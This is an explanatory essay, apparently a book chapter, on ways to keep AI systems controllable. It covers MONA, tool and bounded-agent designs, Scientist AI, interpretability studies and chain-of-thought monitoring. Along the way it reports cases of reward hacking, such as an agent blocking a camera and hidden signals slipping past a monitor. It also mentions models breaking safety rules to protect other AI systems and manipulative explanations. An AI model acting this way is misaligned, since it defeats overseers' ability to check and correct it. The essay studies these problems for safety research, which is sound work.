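The third task was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, less 0.01 for each step it took. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to leave one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended. Farquhar and colleagues had complete control of the grid, so they also tested the agent with noisy approval. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to plan by itself to do well, but even with a lot of noise they found a planning distance at which it completed the task without blocking the camera.

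The method works only if approval reflects whether a step seems good to the overseer, rather than how things turned out. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The hidden signals came back, because a summary with the right tone led the copy to the rewarded decision.

Farquhar and colleagues list several possible sources of approval, and the two safest correspond closely to performable and followable steps. In the first, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. In the second, the overseer approves an action that looks useful for the agent to take, even if the overseer couldn't carry out the rest of the plan. The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than making one.

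Either choice rules out some excellent moves. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered weak enough to watch and correct. Their argument for it gets stronger as agents become more capable, but the evidence still comes from two two-step tasks and one task on a small grid.

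### What an approved step leaves unexamined

MONA removes a reason to set up a trick over several steps, but it does not address tricks that take only one. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the ten tests and prints the expected answers. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. The agent also still has a reason to manipulate the overseer into approving its actions. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can accurately judge, but for a very capable system those steps might have to be very small.

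MONA also doesn't prevent a model from scheming for reasons it acquired elsewhere. It ensures only that this stage of training doesn't reward schemes whose benefits come later. If a model learned to hide information from examples in its training text, a series of approved steps could still contain hidden information. In the loan task, the monitor missed the signal even though it read everything the model wrote.

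Lightman and colleagues' graders and MONA's overseer judge what a model writes or does, so two models that write the same line earn the same reward, however they arrived at it. A grader would approve "36 + 59 = 95" whether the model carried the one or represented the numbers on a helix and added them by rotation. A model could also reach an answer by some unknown route and then write out a textbook derivation, and every line would pass. Step approval therefore restricts the written reasoning, but it restricts the underlying computation only to the extent that the writing is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Making the steps smaller doesn't close this gap, because the grader still sees only the text, and a model with 100 billion parameters performs about two trillion operations to write a ten-token line.

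## Limiting systems to tools or bounded agents

Even if people can't see how a system reasons, they can restrict what it does with its conclusions. A tool AI may reason by any method, but it only gives people information or plans. A bounded agent can act, but only within set limits on its scope, effects or effort.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with the outcomes it predicts along the way and other actions that scored well.

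A cap on cognitive operations would restrict how a system chooses an action, while a tool limit would only stop it from carrying the action out, so a system can satisfy one without the other. Deep Blue compared billions of positions to choose a move, which would exceed the cap, but it is a tool if it only displays the move for a person to play or ignore. Conversely, a developer could build a system that reasons exactly as a careful clerk does, give it a bank account and tell it to make $1 million, and it would be an agent even though it complied with the strictest cap.

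Whether one limit is enough depends on what people can check. A tool that reasons in nonhuman ways is fairly safe if its user can judge the answer without knowing how the tool reached it, as with a driving route, or if a bad answer would do little harm. Capping an agent at humanlike operations might be enough if it works slowly and on a small scale in an accounts office, where other safeguards already catch human mistakes. But when people have to act on high-stakes advice that they can't evaluate, limiting the system to a tool gives them no real control unless they can also follow its reasons.

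### Google Maps and a cure for cancer

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no goal of getting the driver onto a particular road, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could work this way and that AGI probably could too. He was less sure that a general intelligence would always evaluate actions separately from taking them.

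People had told Karnofsky that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of self-improvement, then stop and produce another tool. Others worried that a system would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, but it can recommend collecting more if that would help, and show why. He also doubted that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would bother with safety theory, so he thought security was the way to deal with such people.

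Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is simple in English but hard to turn into a safe program. A program can't score every possible plan for an open-ended problem, so it has to invent good ones. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. People found these results by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new kinds of software, and a planner that did better would need similar abilities. Most of the power and much of the danger therefore come from the calculation that tools and agents share.

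Showing people a plan helps only if they can judge it. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Anyone who makes it is trusting the machine's plan, and a flaw in that plan could do as much damage as if the machine had acted alone. The danger is smaller when people can easily test a plan before carrying it out, as a laboratory can with a protein in a dish but a government can't with a war plan.

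A developer might respond by rewarding the planner for explanations that people understand, but this reward favors explanations chosen for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost. If the developer rewards good outcomes instead, the system may learn to give false explanations that lead people to take the actions it scores highly.

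*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to deal with manipulation. A developer can score a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, ignoring whether anyone will. Making the advice more persuasive then doesn't raise the planner's score, though competition may still favour systems that tell people what they want to hear. Scoring plans this way doesn't help the biologist check the protein.

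### Why tools give way to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents even if tools are safer. The commercial argument is that people add delay. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, automating the rest can at most double the firm's speed. People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

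Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they choose what to learn from. Suppose a boundary lies among 1,000 positions on a line, and a learner can ask which side of the boundary a position is on. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs about ten questions, because each answer halves the range. A learner that is given randomly chosen positions needs on the order of a thousand.

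Agents can also choose their computations and experiments. A network can spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, but one that tries its best movement, learns from the result and tries again can improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, which Gwern counts as training a tool. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

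Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so its extra options can't make it less capable, provided it has enough data to learn when not to use them.

But "action" has a very broad meaning in this argument. A network that selects part of a photograph to examine is acting in Gwern's sense, though it has no power over anything outside the computer, and AlphaGo experimented only within games of Go. These examples show that a good tool may have to make choices while it computes, which Karnofsky's design allows, but not that it needs a bank account or the freedom to run software on other people's machines. The argument is stronger when getting the missing knowledge requires an experiment outside the computer.

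By 2026, agents were widely used. Yu's *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes how the uses of language models broadened from answering questions to assisting people, and then to general-purpose agents. Some agents now make the kinds of choices Gwern had in mind. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes research from the first idea to a finished paper. The work was published in *Nature* in March 2026, and one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes similar systems connected to automated laboratories. They propose hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to start again, although ARIA considers this work to be at an early stage.

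Gwern correctly predicted that developers would build agents. It is harder to tell whether agents spread because they are more intelligent or because they save people work. The invariant subspace proof slightly supports the claim about intelligence, because a tool confined to its original data could not have drawn on the OpenAI result that Claude adapted. But a mathematician could have given a tool the paper containing that result.

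The spread of agents also supports the point, made by several of Karnofsky's readers, that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a user can describe an agent's goals in a language model's input, and the model will write what a person with those goals might write. Ordinary software can then carry out the actions in the reply and feed the results back to the model. The combination acts as an agent even though the model itself hasn't changed.

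### A collection of narrow services

Drexler accepts that people will want the kind of work agents do, but denies that it takes one general agent to do it. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general intelligence consists of a large collection of services such as translation and engineering design. Each does a bounded task with bounded resources and time. The collection is general because it includes services that develop other services. When a client wants something new, these development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test a product, and monitor it in use.

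Drexler expects the collection to keep improving without any service rewriting itself. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, and better development services will help to build still better ones. Meanwhile, the translation product that customers use stays the same until its developers replace it, so they can test each version thoroughly before release. Developers can also train the next version on what many copies encounter, which for self-driving cars can be millions of miles of driving a day.

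Drexler's design limits a system's task rather than its cognitive operations. He thinks an AI translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps at a superhuman level, and he allows its internal workings to be opaque. The translator receives text, produces text and finishes the job, so training for quality and efficiency should direct all that knowledge towards translation. Conjecture wanted people to understand how each part of a system worked, whereas Drexler puts more weight on controlling the information and resources that each part receives.

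The services still have to work together, and this may undo the separation between them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, broadly agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single system does. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one goal-directed agent. If so, CAIS could describe the early period well but be a poor description of the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

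Suppose a company uses separate services to forecast its market, plan its strategy and negotiate its contracts. Information gets lost between them, so the company lets them share a memory, and later lets the planner instruct the negotiator directly. Each change makes sense, but after enough of them the company has an agent that nobody decided to build. Drexler's own list of risks includes services that help people build dangerous agents, and he calls for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging.

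The language models of 2026 provide evidence for both sides of the dispute. The same model can translate, program and plan, so it looks more like a general agent than one product in a collection. But companies still develop models centrally and release them in versions, much as Drexler described.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build an AI system that can be extremely intelligent without having goals. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world before it can escape human control. His nonprofit, LawZero, is therefore trying to build intelligent systems while limiting their goals and means. This is almost the reverse of an operation cap, which restricts a system's reasoning and may leave its goals and means untouched.

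Supporters of the two approaches also disagree about whether machines should resemble people. Those who favor a cap value the resemblance because it makes a machine's mistakes familiar. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model imitating people will acquire their self-preservation and dishonesty along with their knowledge. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not seem to serve any goal their users had given them.

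The proposed system, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories to explain its data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The inference machine averages over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well, instead of using only the best one.

Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a drug equally well. One puts the risk of serious harm at 1% and the other at 41%. If they are equally simple, the system's estimate is 21%. If the 41% theory is one bit longer, it counts half as much as the other, and the estimate falls to about 14%. A system that relied on the simpler theory alone would report 1%.

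The training data would also separate facts from claims. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including text by people who are lying or pursuing power. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that Scientist AI would record most text only as something a particular source wrote at a particular time, and would estimate the probability that the source was right. It would treat a political manifesto, for example, as evidence about its author rather than as an example to copy.

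*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called consequence-invariance, which means that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, so training would not reward it for causing a defeat. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers could add the actual results to the data for a later training run.

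Those forecasts could serve as a safety check. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software would use the predictor to estimate how likely certain harms are with and without the release. It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the risk too much. The predictor could check agents' proposed actions in the same way. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences.

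This design answers part of Gwern's argument. Scientist AI could identify an experiment for which its leading theories predict different results, and a person could decide whether to run it. The system would get much of the benefit of choosing its own data but would still have to wait for the person.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. In simplified notation,

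chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that training might start from are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

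They expect R to be tiny because the harms in question would require a predictor to understate risks in a coordinated way, often across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm. But the theorem doesn't give a value for either. If the networks that training reaches most easily also have hidden goals, C could be large even though nobody rewarded those goals. The paper also specifies what a method for separating facts from claims must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished method.

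Even a perfectly honest predictor can become part of an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers. The safety check should block dangerous requests, but whoever controls the system can loosen or remove it. The 2026 guarantee covers neither misuse nor the safety of agents built around the predictor. Scientist AI might prevent a system from developing its own goals, but it can't ensure that the goals of the system's owner are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and also call for laws and international treaties.

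### Agents with limited reach

The physicist Anthony Aguirre defines tool AI differently in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), generality (having a broad scope and adapting to new tasks) and intelligence (competence at mental work). He defines tool AI as AI that people can control, and the kinds that worry him least include systems that are autonomous but not general. A self-driving car is an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it carries out its own plans, but it could count as a tool by Aguirre's because it only drives.

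An operation cap doesn't target this combination directly. It may limit intelligence, but a system built entirely from steps a person could perform might still be as autonomous and general as a person.

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes letting AI agents act autonomously but confining each to one field. A bounded AI could have large effects within that field, subject to constraints, and very little effect outside it. Mateusz hopes there is a "Goldilocks zone" in which systems are strong enough at some things to provide much of the benefit of superintelligence but too weak at others to cause a catastrophe. Quantilizers limit how far an agent's choices depart from human ones, but they don't limit where the effects can spread.

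One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It could read the literature, design experiments and run them on cells or lab-grown miniature organs. A person or a conventional program would check each experiment beforehand, and promising drugs would still go through full animal and human trials. The assistant would need to know a lot of chemistry, but its developers would try to keep it from becoming good at persuasion or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere.

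Keeping a system weak in these ways also makes it easier to stop. An assistant that can't manipulate its operators or copy itself can't do much to prevent them from switching it off. The more damage a system could do, or the less certain its developers are about its limits, the more confident they need to be that they can interrupt it. Mateusz thinks a system could usually exceed the level at which its weakness alone makes it safe and still be weak enough to interrupt, which would give developers some margin for error.

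That margin depends on people noticing harmful effects before they become unacceptable. They can notice when a robot starts to damage laboratory equipment, but a drug that causes disease 20 years later gives no such warning, and switching off the assistant that designed it would not help the people who had taken it. Mateusz's example relies on the trials to catch such a drug, so the protection comes more from medical regulation than from any limit on the AI.

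It may also be impossible to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Another of Mateusz's examples is a programming agent that is meant to write good software but be unable to deliberately insert security holes. Knowing how to prevent a security hole is a large part of knowing how to create one. Mateusz acknowledges that such overlaps are common, and he rules out automating AI safety research as a whole because people don't understand the field well enough to set the limits.

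He points out that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, which shows that a system can have some abilities without others. He also cites AlphaFold, which is useful to biologists and poses no catastrophic risk by itself. AlphaFold is the better example, because its developers built it for a narrow purpose. The gaps in o1's abilities were accidents of training that later models might not share, as Mateusz recognises. He also repeats the view that language models have not yet done anything important, which is out of date since the mathematical results of 2026.

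A commenter objected that successfully building bounded systems wouldn't stop anyone from building stronger ones. Convincing the leading companies would not be enough, because progress would soon put dangerous AI within reach of many others. Mateusz replied that people's views of the risks and benefits depend partly on which kinds of AI are available, so a useful bounded system might change their choices, though he didn't claim this would be easy. The commenter wanted bounded systems to aim instead for a "pivotal act", a decisive action such as preventing anyone from building dangerous AI. Mateusz was open to something in this direction, but a system that could stop every other AI project would probably need some of the abilities that a bounded AI is supposed to lack.

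## Whether models compute the way people do

A developer can check whether an agent stays within its assigned field by watching what it does. Checking whether it stays within a cap on its cognitive operations is harder, because two systems can reach identical answers through different steps. Researchers have looked for those steps inside networks, starting with simple tasks such as addition.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

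*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrived at particular answers. A single neuron in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a stand-in for part of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They used it to diagram the features that had influenced an answer, then tested the diagram by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

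For 36 + 59, the diagram has two paths. One adds approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using what is in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, the model's answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced this longer exchange too and found the same two paths, so the question had not caused the model to switch to that method.

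Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own method of adding during training. Its explanation can be false without being a lie, since the model may have no access to how it adds. People are in a similar position with skills such as recognising a face. But an inspector still can't find out whether a model complies with an operation cap by asking it.

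Even with the diagram, whether the model passes inspection depends on which cap is being enforced. A person could add this way, by guessing that the sum is in the low nineties and working out that it ends in 5. The guess only has to be within about five of the correct sum. The method would therefore satisfy a cap that only requires steps a person could perform, but a strict same-method rule might forbid it because children learn a different method at school.

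Whether a model's method counts as humanlike also depends on how closely one looks. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models also represents a number's size and its last digit separately, so it may be much the same method described in more detail. A person can estimate a size and look up a digit, but nobody adds by rotating points on a helix.

The model also uses its addition table where few people would think of adding. In one text, it had to predict the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

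Some of its other methods are more familiar. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin, though it also used a more direct shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step mattered. The model also planned rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before starting the next line, then wrote a line that led up to the word. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. A reader could not tell from the model's answers that it plans a rhyme much as a person might but adds in a way that few people do.

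### A model trained on psychology experiments

Training a model on human decisions might make its reasoning more human. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They rewrote the records of 160 experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In many of the experiments, people chose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Others tested memory or learning. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to predict each choice. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

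Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, was tested on the remaining 10%. It gave the choices those people made an average probability of 64% (a geometric mean), compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for a collection of models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These figures are converted from negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

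Centaur also made good predictions in experiments it had not seen. It was trained on a decision task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted choices well when the story was about magic carpets instead. It also did well when a third option was added to a two-option game, and it predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training data contained no such problems. In another test, based on a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. The human participants in that study had shown the same pattern.

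Binz and colleagues see such a model as an important step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the idea that replicating people's behaviour indicates that a model's mechanisms are like theirs. It also argues that anyone judging a fine-tuned model needs to examine its training data carefully. For example, if most people in an experiment repeat their last choice, a model can predict their choices well by learning that habit, without learning how anyone weighs the options.

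Memory shows why the difference matters. People who try to repeat a list of twenty items from memory will make mistakes. Centaur is a language model and can look back at every item in its input, so nothing in its design makes it forget. To predict human mistakes, it has to learn when people forget and assign the right probabilities to their wrong answers. That could work well for lists like those in its training data, but there is little reason to expect the model to show the same limit in a different kind of task.

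The way Binz and colleagues trained Centaur adds to this worry. They left all of Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number. Centaur still did about as well as Llama on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks, and sometimes better. This is reassuring for psychologists who want a versatile model, but it is a problem for developers who want to hold a system to human limits. A model can make human-looking choices and still be able to do whatever else the original model could, much as Maia-2 kept its expert chess knowledge while imitating a beginner.

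The best evidence that Centaur shares more than behaviour with people comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used the model's internal numbers to predict the brain activity of 94 people as they made decisions. Centaur's numbers predicted it better than Llama's, though neither model had been trained on brain data. But the predictions could succeed because a brain and a model both track the same information, such as which option was rewarded last time, even if they use it differently. Showing that they perform the same operation would take something more like the Texas experiment, in which researchers change an internal state and check whether the answer changes as their account predicts.

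An operation cap needs evidence that a model works the way people do, not only that it behaves like them. If a model's behaviour matches people's, its errors will be familiar in situations where someone has compared the two. Supporters of the cap also want its errors to be familiar in new situations, which depends on how the model works. A model can predict people's behaviour well without working the way they do. Maia predicted people's chess moves better when it didn't look ahead, even though people do look ahead.

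### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that many concepts human players use could be read accurately from the program's internal numbers, so a system can evidently arrive at human concepts without imitating people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to people.

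Schut and colleagues started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something difficult. In each position, AlphaZero searches possible continuations and chooses one. They compared the network's internal numbers along the chosen line with those along rejected lines. They looked for weighted combinations of those numbers that stayed at least as high along the chosen line as along the others, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. They favoured combinations that used fewer numbers. Each combination was a candidate concept, defined without human labels.

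To filter out useless candidate concepts, the researchers tested whether each could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To find concepts that were new to people, they then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the network's representations of its own games could reconstruct it better than its representations of the human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

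The human students were four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
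|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the other. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, and the later puzzles may have been easier, so the figures are encouraging but don't establish how much the teaching helped.

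The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked an enemy pawn into advancing, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, and in one line this made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

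Teaching another concept, giving up material for space, didn't work. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected its move in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. They suspect the players fell back on old habits.

If people can learn machine concepts, the set of steps they can follow can grow. Before the lesson, even a world-class player might have seen the bishop move as a waste of time. Afterwards, the player could follow it and find similar moves without help. A cap defined by what people can do or check would therefore loosen as they learned, even if nobody changed the rule.

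Training reviewers to understand new machine concepts could make the cap less restrictive, because developers would not have to hold systems to what reviewers already understand. But the rule would have to specify whose understanding counts. A chess concept that four elite grandmasters only partly absorbed is still too difficult for nearly all other players. Training can also teach people to accept bad reasoning. A chess player can test a new idea by seeing whether it wins games, but a reviewer who learns a machine's way of judging economic policies might wait years to find out whether it was any good.

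Some of AlphaZero's strength comes from computing power, which Schut and colleagues distinguish from its knowledge and say cannot be transferred to people. They also chose concepts that another network could learn from examples, so their study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### What an inspector could check now

The addition study remains one of the clearest views of a language model's operations, but its method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the model's computation. Each diagram also explains only one token, so a 500-token page would need 500 diagrams. At the same success rate, about 375 of them would be unsatisfactory.

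Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, long aimed to understand networks completely by describing their components and how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved hard to get, while translating internal activity into text has been easier. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

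Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. A famous neuron in one image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in an early model's last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and flaws in that model's design. With ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the same layer became easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

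If he is right, checking a model's operations may be much more practical than it has seemed. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. An inspector would also need to know how the neurons work together.

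A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard statistical methods detected activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods for interpreting AI can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose connections are still random. It recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For addition, an inspector would have to show that the two-path account predicts the effects of tampering with the model better than an account based on carrying.

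Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to turn some of its internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this process explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, although they became more informative as training went on.

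To test the tool, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to discover it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The translations sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Translating each set of numbers also takes hundreds of tokens, so translating everything a model does is impractical.

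The tool is better suited to finding out what a model is thinking than how it reached that thought. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the translations suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. That information would be useful to an inspector looking for deception. But the translation "the sum ends in 5" would be equally accurate whether the model had carried a one or looked up the last digit.

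Tools that recover intermediate results come closer to what an operation cap requires. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate results used in reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. With such a tool, an inspector might see Texas appear between Dallas and Austin. To learn whether the answer depended on Texas or came from the shortcut, the inspector would still have to replace Texas with California and check whether the answer changed.

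## Whether written reasoning shows the steps that matter

Reading what a model writes is much easier than altering its internal numbers to see what changes. Before answering a hard question, most current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, largely in ordinary language. If a model had to reason this way, limiting it to steps people can follow might take little extra work, because a reviewer could check the steps by reading them. This works only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had done an addition, its explanation was easy to follow but wrong.

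### When a model has to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for reading a model's written reasoning. About 40 researchers wrote it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper distinguishes reasoning that a model must write down to finish a task from reasoning that it tends to write down even when it doesn't need to.

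The distinction comes from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Each token passes up through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input.

The number of layers therefore limits how many operations a model can do in a row, each depending on the last, before it has to write something. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each able to do one such operation, and it must start with a number and apply 300 rules, where each result determines the next rule. The model has to write down at least two intermediate results. A person would want paper for this and for adding 128 numbers, but the model can do the addition without writing down any intermediate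 results. It can add the numbers in 64 pairs, then add those results in 32 pairs, and finish after seven rounds.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use their chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The first claim follows from the transformer's design, while the second is based on experience that models learn language from people and tend to use it as people do. Nothing in the design prevents a model from giving words its own meanings, so people might be unable to understand the reasoning it has to write down. Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model may write down only some of the relevant reasoning and do the rest internally.

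Even text that the model needs can leave out a lot. In the example with 300 rules, a reader sees two numbers but not the operations between them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A cap that limits a model to steps people can follow needs both. A language model assigns the scores after reading the text, which makes the method easy to run, but a tidy derivation written around an answer that the model being scored already had would score well on both.

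### Hints that change the answer

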